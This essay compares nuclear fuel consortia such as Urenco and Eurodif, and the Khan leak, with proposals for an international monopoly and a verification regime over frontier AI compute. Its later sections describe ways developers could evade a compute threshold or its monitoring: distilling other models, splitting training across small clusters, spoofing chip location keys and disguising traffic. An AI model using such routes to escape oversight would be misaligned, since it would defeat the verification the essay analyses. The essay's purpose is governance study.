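Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, commissioned that report in 2004 from an international group of experts serving in a personal capacity. They judged each arrangement by two tests. "Assurance of supply" means that a customer can count on getting fuel at a competitive price, whatever its political relations with the supplier. "Assurance of non-proliferation" means that the arrangement does not help anyone get a bomb. For the second test, the experts considered theft and diversion of material, leaks of know-how, secret parallel programmes, and "breakout", in which the host country expels the foreign staff and runs the plant for itself.

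They sorted the options into three types:

- guarantees of supply without shared ownership, given by enrichment companies, a group of governments or the IAEA;
- conversion of existing national plants into multinational ones;
- construction of new joint plants.

Fuel supply guarantees are easy to set up and spread no know-how, but they leave the customer dependent on the supplier's government. A joint plant gives its members a stake in the supply and lets them watch one another. If it replaces several national plants, inspectors also have fewer sites to cover. But it may teach more people how to enrich uranium.

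The experts recommended starting with long-term commercial contracts backed by governments, followed by guarantees involving the IAEA, such as a fuel bank. They also favoured voluntary conversion of existing plants and new joint plants, particularly regional ones. If nuclear power expanded greatly, they thought the world might need stronger arrangements covering whole regions or continents. They warned that it was hard to find an arrangement that did well on both tests. The two European consortia they studied, Urenco and Eurodif, had each done better on one test than the other.

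### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges when they agreed in March 1970 to work together. Their agreement, the Treaty of Almelo, appears in full in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Industrial partners from the three countries then founded Urenco, which enriches uranium for electricity companies. They wanted a secure supply at a price none of them could achieve alone.

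Urenco's managers run the business, and a Joint Committee of the three governments supervises them and can give the companies binding orders. The committee decides on safeguards, secrecy rules, the sites of major plants, and any transfer of equipment or information outside the three countries. Each government has one vote and every decision must be unanimous, so any one government can stop a sale of centrifuge technology.

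Urenco is much closer than Euratom to the 1946 plan because it is jointly owned and operated. Article III of the treaty even creates a small monopoly by forbidding the three governments to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. The ban does not apply to other countries or other methods of enrichment, and a member may leave on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years.

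The partnership also helped West Germany enter the enrichment business. A plant on German soil was politically sensitive in the early 1970s, so the first German-owned capacity went into a joint Dutch-German plant in the Netherlands, which an international team operated. This gives some support to the consultants' claim that joint operation can calm suspicion, although the three countries were already allies.

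The partners found merging their work harder than signing the treaty. They had planned to develop a single centrifuge, but none wanted to write off its own investment, so in 1974 they agreed to continue with separate designs. They also dropped equal ownership of every plant, and at one stage each country held a 90 per cent share in the plants on its own territory. Urenco began to operate as one international organisation only in 1993, designing plants in Britain, making centrifuges in the Netherlands and doing research in Germany. The IAEA experts thought that a country which left after that could keep its existing plant running, but would have difficulty making centrifuges for a new one.

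### How Khan obtained the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO in 1972, a Dutch engineering company that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. *The Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, says he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the partners planned to build at Almelo. His employers let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translation. He also visited the production area, where somebody saw him carrying a writing pad, and he asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings. In 1975 the Dutch took him off the project, and he returned to Pakistan.

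Khan got this opportunity because the partners were sharing their designs. A purely Dutch programme would have had no secret German documents for him to translate. A veteran of the programme quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* said the Dutch partner was "in a hurry" to set up the German machine, and so gave Khan a lot of data on it.

The partners' rules should have prevented this, because they let citizens of a fourth country see confidential information only if the Joint Committee agreed. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the British parliament that nobody had sought clearance for Khan or informed the committee when he left for Pakistan (Hansard, 1979). The Dutch did not report the breach to their partners until years later. Britain asked for a full account in April 1979, after the allegations had appeared in the press.

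People at the Dutch sites had noticed Khan behaving oddly, which is the kind of scrutiny that supporters of multinational staffing hope for. But each government enforced the security rules on its own territory, and the Dutch authorities did not share what they knew. The British and West German governments therefore never heard of the case and could not use their vote on who could see the designs.

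Pakistan copied the centrifuges and used the copies to make highly enriched uranium for bombs, which it tested in 1998. Khan's network then supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The centrifuges inspectors found at Natanz, Iran, in 2003 were based on early Urenco designs. Iraq obtained centrifuge blueprints separately, from experts at MAN Technologie, a German firm that worked with Urenco. An investigation in the 1990s found no evidence that Urenco's own employees had passed technology to outsiders, but the company restricted access for consultants and contractors.

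Separate national programmes might have leaked too. Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, took his knowledge to West Germany in 1956 and later to the United States, well before anyone owned an enrichment plant jointly. But once the partners pooled their designs, a lapse by one country's contractor could expose the work of all three.

### Eurodif and its Iranian shareholder

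France protected its technology by sharing much less of it. Eurodif, founded in 1973, built a single diffusion plant in France with investors from Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. The investors were entitled to shares of the enriched uranium, but France ran the plant and kept the design of the porous barriers to itself. The IAEA experts considered this the better model when most partners did not already know how to enrich uranium, and preferred Urenco's when most partners did.

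Eurodif's foreign partners had to rely on French judgement about switching from diffusion to centrifuges, because they had no access to the detailed assessment of the risks. By the early 2000s diffusion could no longer compete with centrifuges. The French company Areva obtained the centrifuge technology by buying half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business, and a 2005 treaty between France and the three Urenco governments covered the technology's use.

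Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* recounts that the Shah lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 towards the Eurodif enrichment plant, in return for the right to buy 10 per cent of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. The government that took power in the 1979 revolution had little interest in nuclear power. It cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, and France and Iran disputed the money for more than a decade.

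By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France replied that the contract had expired the previous year. In July the foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement when Iran made deliveries of enriched uranium a condition, according to French newspaper reports cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The newspapers pointed out that Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the uranium. Under the settlement reached at the end of the year, Iran received $1.6 billion but no uranium.

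Iran nevertheless kept an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, because it owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that held 25 per cent of Eurodif. In 2007 a French spokesperson said that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium, and that France had blocked Iran's dividends under UN sanctions (French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Iran's Position within EURODIF* (2007)).

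Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel. They leave out that Iran cancelled first and that France repaid the loan with interest. But they are right that a shareholder with no control over the plant can be left without fuel. France's refusal to supply Iran counts against Eurodif as a source of fuel, but it helped non-proliferation by keeping enriched uranium from a country that had begun a secret centrifuge programme in 1985.

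Italy had taken a 23 per cent share of Eurodif's output, but it built fewer reactors than it expected and had to keep paying for uranium it could not use. As Italy and Iran reduced their involvement, the French share grew and Eurodif became less multinational.

### Angarsk and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Russia and Kazakhstan set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, in 2007. It resembles Eurodif but has fewer assets for its foreign shareholders to own. In a statement circulated as the IAEA's *Establishment, Structure and Operation of the International Uranium Enrichment Centre* (2007), Russia promised members guaranteed access to enrichment and a share of any profits, but no enrichment technology. At first the centre had no enrichment machines of its own. It was to place orders with the Russian plant next door, according to PIR Center's *International Uranium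 Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (2022).

Ukraine and Armenia joined the Angarsk centre later. *Ukraine is finally joining the Angarsk center* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010) reported that Ukraine planned to take a 10 per cent stake. Russia's guarantee of enrichment was of little use to Ukraine once the two countries were at war. In November 2023, during Russia's invasion, the Ukrainian nuclear company Energoatom (2023) announced a contract with Urenco for enriched uranium until 2035. Ukraine's energy minister called the deal a step towards pushing Russia out of the world nuclear market.

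The Angarsk site also holds 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries that cannot buy fuel for political reasons. Russia pays for the reserve, and the IAEA can call on it. The IAEA also bought about 90 tonnes of its own, to have a stock that did not belong to a supplier government, and stored it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. Deliveries finished in December 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium* reported that the second consignment was Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant. Even an internationally owned reserve therefore relied on a national enrichment plant.

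The bank puts a material under international ownership, but it does not involve running a plant internationally or banning anyone else's plants. It spreads no know-how, and customers can use it without giving up enrichment. It is also too small to replace the normal supplier of a country with several reactors, though it could help such a country get through an interruption in supply.

| | Owner | Operator | Holder of the technology | Who can be refused |
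| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urenco | British, Dutch and German shareholders | Urenco | The partners jointly | Foreign customers, if one of the three governments objects |
| Eurodif | France, with Belgian, Italian, Spanish and indirect Iranian stakes | France | France | Iran, which had no right to the product after 1991 |
| Angarsk centre | Russia, with small foreign stakes | Russia | Russia | Foreign members, if Russia breaks its guarantee |
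| IAEA fuel bank | IAEA owns the uranium | Kazakh company stores it | No enrichment on site | Countries that do not meet the IAEA's conditions |

### National plants remained lawful

None of these arrangements stopped other countries from building their own enrichment plants. Urenco's three governments restricted only themselves. Iran was building centrifuges while it still had a financial interest in Eurodif, and the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* describes Angarsk as a way to assure supply without restricting national programmes. A new national plant might worry the other shareholders, but building it would not in itself be a clear violation, as the 1946 consultants wanted it to be.

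The IAEA experts concluded that a binding rule allowing only multilateral plants to enrich uranium would change the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Article IV protects each member's right to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept the rule only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear powers had taken further steps towards disarmament. The experts saw little chance of this happening soon and recommended voluntary arrangements.

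Later proposals listed by the US National Academies include a 2007 German plan for an enrichment plant on extraterritorial ground and an Austrian plan to put the fuel cycle under multilateral control. Nobody has built the German plant or adopted the Austrian plan. Governments were more willing to pay for a fuel reserve than to give up the right to make fuel.

### A consortium with Iran

Proposals for a joint plant with Iran ran into the same difficulty. In the mid-2000s, Russia suggested that Iran give up enrichment at home and take a share in a joint venture in Russia. Iran gave mixed responses, then expanded its own plants.

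The idea returned in the spring of 2025, when Oman mediated talks between the United States and Iran. Press reports described a regional consortium that might include Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and would make reactor fuel under IAEA inspection. According to those reports, the American offer at the end of May would have let Iran keep enriching to a low level for a limited time, but required it to stop once the consortium was supplying fuel. The Americans wanted the shared plant outside Iran. Iranian officials said they could accept a consortium, but not as a substitute for enrichment on Iranian territory. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly rejected the American proposal on 4 June, and Israel attacked Iran on 13 June.

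The disagreement over location was partly about whether to follow Urenco's model or Eurodif's. A plant abroad, controlled by others, would have made Iran what it had been in France, a shareholder that the host could refuse to supply. A plant in Iran would have left the centrifuges where the government could seize them. It might also have spread know-how to Iran's neighbours, since Iran was the only one of the three countries with an enrichment industry. The consortium could have kept the other partners' staff away from the centrifuges, but they would then have been less able to tell whether Iran was misusing the machines.

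Foreign engineers working in the plant every day might still have noticed changes that visiting inspectors would miss. But they could not have seen a second plant elsewhere in Iran. A consortium would have made such a plant unlawful only if Iran had also agreed to give up national enrichment.

After the attacks of 2025 and 2026, negotiators turned to the uranium Iran had already enriched. In September 2026 Iran offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party, according to sources quoted in *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026). A draft framework reported in *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (i24NEWS, 2026) included a possible transfer abroad, with China and Russia as guarantors of the agreement. Iran's security chief has publicly ruled out sending the uranium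 abroad, according to *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (RFE/RL). Moving the stock would lengthen the time Iran would need to make a bomb, but Iran and the United States would still have to agree on whether Iran could enrich more.

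## Which part of AI development could be made an international monopoly?

Every attempt to control the bomb, from the 1946 plan to the proposed consortium with Iran, has relied on the fact that nobody can build one without uranium or plutonium. Barnard and colleagues wrote that their problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They called established facts of this kind "firm anchor points" for a system of control. A monopoly over frontier AI would need to cover a part of AI development that developers can't do without, that outsiders can see, and that an international body could take over without also taking over ordinary computing.

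### Compute as a counterpart to uranium

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues proposed compute as the best point of control, and added an appendix comparing it with uranium. They gave four reasons. Suppliers can withhold chips. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making advanced chips. Uranium had similar advantages in 1946. Geologists expected to find rich deposits only under special conditions, and the Authority could have weighed the ore and refused to supply it.

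The comparison is weaker in other respects. A bomb cannot be made without fissile material, but nobody knows of a minimum amount of compute for a dangerous AI system, and the amount needed for any given ability keeps falling. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, whereas businesses of every kind use compute. A chip can train one model after another, so a diverted chip is more like a small stolen reactor than a stolen load of ore. Trained models, unlike plutonium, can also be copied.

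Sastry and colleagues acknowledged some of these problems. They wrote that better algorithms and hardware limit what compute controls can achieve, as do specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to review periodically which technologies they control.

### From chip factories to finished models

The table rates six parts of AI development as candidates for a monopoly.

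| Candidate | Scarce? | Visible to outsiders? | Separable from ordinary use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip factories | Yes, a few plants make nearly all advanced AI chips | Yes | Partly, since they also make other processors |
| Large clusters | Fairly, but companies are building more | Mostly | Poorly, since the same machines train and run models |
| Training runs above a threshold | Yes, if the threshold is high | Only with access to the data centre or its records | Fairly well |
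| Stored weights | No, copying costs almost nothing | No | No |
| Algorithmic research | Few people lead it, but many can do it | Hardly | No |
| Large-scale use of models | No | The buildings are, but not the purpose | No |

Chip factories are the closest match to uranium mines. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, using memory and lithography machines from a handful of suppliers. New manufacturing methods have usually taken decades to mature, so Barnett does not expect anyone to make such chips in small workshops soon. An international body that owned the factories and had the sole right to make AI chips could lease the chips on conditions, as the Authority would have leased fuel. But the factories also make many other processors, so the body would have to run that production too or separate the two businesses.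 It would also control only new chips. Barnett thinks chips already sold would be considerably harder to track, partly because smugglers leave few records and armed forces may refuse to open their data centres.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so an international body that wanted to own the clusters would know where to start. But if it took over every large cluster, it would also have to run online services and scientific computing unrelated to training frontier models. The leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and they use part of that to answer customers' questions rather than to train models.

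### A threshold for training runs

A narrower monopoly would reserve only the largest training runs. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), which is roughly the speed of an H100, and utilisation is 40 per cent. Then 10,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and reach 10²⁵ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Sixteen chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers, would do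 about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so they would need 50 years to reach 10²⁵.

This gap makes a threshold attractive. Most people who use AI never train a model, so the rule would not affect them. But governments would have to choose the number carefully. The hardware OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, could have done 10²⁵ operations in about four hours if all of it had worked on one job at the same utilisation. A monopoly meant only for the frontier would need a much higher threshold.

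Governments would also have to decide which operations count towards a compute threshold. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Lambert (2026) judges in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining. Reflection AI, for example, pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for another four. A threshold that counted only pretraining would have missed more than 60 per cent of that chip time. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to generate attempts, so it can look a lot like ordinary use.

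### Weights, research and use

Once a developer has trained a model, the international body would have little left to monopolise. Barnett puts the weights of the largest published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. Barnett also doubts that a government could prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The body could control the weights of models it trained itself, as long as nobody stole them, but legal title to a published model would give it no control over the copies.

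Research is hard to reserve for a different reason, which is that it can be almost invisible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared six years of training methods using runs of at most 10¹⁹ operations. On the figures above, one chip could finish the largest of those runs in about seven hours. Few people can advance the frontier, however, and Barnett thinks other governments might notice if one recruited many of them for a secret programme. Oppenheimer's 1947 rule would have forbidden only explosives research that needed a lot of nuclear fuel. A similar rule for AI would reserve experiments that need a large cluster and leave small ones unrestricted.

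A monopoly on large-scale use would be the most disruptive of the six. Outsiders can see a data centre from the air, but they can't tell whether its models are helping customers with their accounts or designing a weapon. Barnett would let people keep running existing models, on the grounds that they are not yet catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a model that was, governments would have to monitor even small clusters.

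The most workable monopoly would therefore cover chip factories, the largest training runs, and the clusters that carry them out. These are the nearest equivalents of uranium mines and plutonium-producing reactors. Smaller clusters and less capable models would stay in national and private hands, as research reactors would have under the 1946 plan. Barnett draws the lines in similar places but proposes a ban with monitoring instead of an international owner. Either arrangement would last only as long as the training threshold still separated more capable models from less capable ones.

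### How quickly a threshold erodes

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the models that matched earlier ones with the least compute and taking a subjectively weighted average of the results.

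The next table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today. The last column shows how long until 16 of today's chips could train an equally capable model within a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after one year | Time until 16 chips are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 3½ years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | About 20 months |
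| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | About 11 months |

No single row is a reliable basis for planning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found yearly reductions ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. The median was about tenfold, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

The table may also exaggerate what a small cluster could do, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two such improvements could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In tests that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design in a very small run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Patel and Han found slower progress in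 their small runs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year. However, they tested only public methods and only pretraining.

These tests leave out distillation, a shortcut for anyone trying to evade the monopoly. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. If the international body sold access to its models, customers could train their own models on the answers. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, since a country cannot improve its centrifuges by buying electricity from somebody else's reactor.

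A developer could also divide a large training run among many small sites. If this lost no efficiency, 50 clusters of 16 chips, each far too small to attract attention, could together reach 10²⁵ operations in a year, but slow connections between the sites would waste some of the compute. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But competent developers might be able to disguise the traffic, and monitoring smaller clusters would require intrusive searches of many more buildings.

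AI systems are starting to do some of the research that erodes the threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation based on internal data, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the tenfold change in the table also came twice as fast, it would take 10 months instead of 20.

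A monopoly on large clusters might slow this down by keeping outsiders from running the experiments needed to show that large-scale methods work. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such methods would slow AI systems that were improving AI software without extra compute, but guesses that the effect would be small. Barnett concludes that governments would have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Otherwise the international body would have to keep lowering its threshold, each time taking over work from more universities and ordinary companies.

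### Denatured plutonium

The line the consultants drew in 1946 between safe and dangerous work soon moved for the denatured fuel in licensed power reactors, which mattered to their plan. Plutonium-240, an isotope that builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, was supposed to spoil plutonium fuel for bombs. It gives off stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed its plutonium and so weaken the explosion.

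After 1946, weapon designers learned to cope with this. In 1977 the American government disclosed that in 1962 it had exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium. Even a simple early design that went off too soon could produce a blast equivalent to roughly a thousand tonnes of TNT, which is small for an atomic bomb but still very destructive. The IAEA now applies its 8-kilogram figure to almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes.

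The idea of denaturing uranium has held up better. Uranium-235 mixed with enough uranium-238 is useless for a bomb, and the IAEA still relies on this when it treats uranium enriched below 20 per cent as less urgent. But centrifuges have made the mixture much easier to separate again. The consultants also saw no foreseeable way to sustain the sun's fusion reactions on Earth, but the United States exploded a fusion device in 1952. That error would have damaged their plan less, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and so still needs uranium or plutonium.

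A physical limit on the connections between AI chips, one of the measures that Sastry and colleagues list, could work like denaturing. The chips would be useful in small groups but hard to combine for a large training run. An international body could lease them widely, as the Authority would have leased denatured fuel. But better methods of distributed training could later make the limit ineffective, as better bomb designs made denaturing with plutonium-240 ineffective, and by then the chips would be in thousands of buildings around the world.

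### Limits on ability instead of compute

A rule could avoid some of this erosion by limiting what models can do instead of the compute that goes into them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a new algorithm produced a better model from the same compute, the score would reflect an improvement that a compute threshold would miss. Developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to pass it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

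On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

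OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. It gives GPT-4 a score of about 0.91 and a model that began to produce mathematical breakthroughs a score of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, scores would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, which would leave negotiators little time to agree on a first limit.

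Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It reflects only pretraining, so it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could game it easily, and a perplexity limit would encourage them to shift their efforts to reinforcement learning.

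OpenAI's older models support the first objection. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for several of them. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had perplexity scores between 0.902 and 0.904, while their results on Anthropic's general index of ability rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity score, 0.876, but reached only 137 on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all its progress came from later stages of training.

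Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Models read text in fragments called tokens. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI. An international body could solve this by scoring every model per character on the same text, but it would need access to the models.

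Another weakness of basing a monopoly on a limit on ability is that developers can forecast a model's perplexity but can't measure it until they have trained the model, and by then someone could copy the weights. An international body that reserved the most capable models for itself would still have to control large clusters to stop others from training them. Tests of ability would be more useful for deciding when to lower the compute threshold.

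## How much could inspectors establish about national and private AI laboratories?

A limit on training compute is enforceable only if outsiders can tell when somebody crosses it. Inspectors would have to find the world's AI chips and then work out what the chips were doing. If governments also wanted to limit what models can do, inspectors would have to test the models, which is harder.

### Finding the chips

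Nuclear inspectors start from a government's declaration of its uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a chip registry. The manufacturer would give every AI chip an identity number and report who bought it, later owners would report any move, and auditors would visit data centres at random to check that the chips are there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed introducing the registry first, then a traceable chain of custody and random audits. Belfield also found that the supply chain for chips is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

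A registry of new chips leaves out those already sold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that old chips matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They propose that intelligence agencies and police search for the old chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and inspections.

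Satellite images and electricity records are good for finding large sites. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, as much as several thousand homes. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens, and nobody would notice them from the air. Satellite images also can't show whether a large building holds AI chips or ordinary servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends relying mainly on tracking chips and less on searching for secret data centres.

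Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them and install cameras to check that none leaves. A location check built into the chips could replace some inspection visits. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The method might reveal only the chip's general location, so a government could keep the exact address secret. But the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

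### Working out what the chips are doing

The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors need to know how the chips are used as well as how many there are. "Compute accounting" works much like the accounting of nuclear material at a plant. The operator logs every job, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can, then assess whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden training run.

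Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations. At the H100 speed and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, a run of that size takes about 690,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 90 per cent of them to rule out such a run that month. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for about 99 per cent. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants. An operator could also spread the forbidden run over many months, leaving only a small share of each month's chip-hours unexplained.

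Inspectors can verify a logged training job by repeating part of it. The operator saves snapshots of the model as training proceeds. Inspectors pick a stretch at random, load the snapshot from its start, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next snapshot. Suppose a company hides a forbidden run behind 20 false entries in a log of 1,000 jobs. Inspectors who repeat 50 jobs have about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry, and repeating 100 raises this to 88 per cent. The method can't reveal jobs that the company left out of the log or ran on chips that nobody declared. It also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

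Other methods need less access to the work itself. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip responds late, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Power consumption might also help distinguish training from other work, but probably not if a government is trying to disguise it.

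Monitoring the traffic in and out of a cluster looks more promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Inspectors could allow a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text but not training updates. They would need to examine the cables, but would not need to see the code. The limit would not prevent training inside the group, and better methods of distributed training could make it less effective.

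A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip connected to. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Engineers have not yet shown that such a device would withstand years of attack by a government with its own chip laboratories.

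Inspectors can also interview staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for interviews to cover a good share of them. An engineer or a whistleblower might reveal a project that no instrument was set up to detect. However, a government running a secret military programme could select loyal staff and threaten the rest. In South Africa, interviews helped inspectors reconstruct the old weapons programme because the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

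*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which dates from November 2024, estimates how soon inspectors could use these methods.

| Method | Access required | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts and cameras | Entry to data centres | Could start immediately |
| Location checks | New chips, or an extra processor beside old ones | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
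| Traffic limits | Physical access, but no code | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Repeating declared work | Code, data and snapshots | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors | Installation on every chip | Less than two years to design and test one version, then fitting it to existing chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Staff who can speak safely | Usable now, with strong precedent |

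Most of the methods it covers, including several not in the table, needed years of research. The methods that inspectors could use immediately rely heavily on people. Stationing ten inspectors at each of the 60 or so very large AI data centres that were open or under construction in July 2026 would take about 600 people, roughly twice the IAEA's inspectorate, and smaller sites would need more.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

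Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, combined most of these methods in a draft treaty. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They want the ban to last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

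A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that handled monitoring. The council's own proactive decisions would need consensus. The council would also approve challenge inspections, in which suspicious sites are inspected at another country's request. If these also needed consensus, either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly guards against this by protecting each country's right to use its own satellites and other intelligence.

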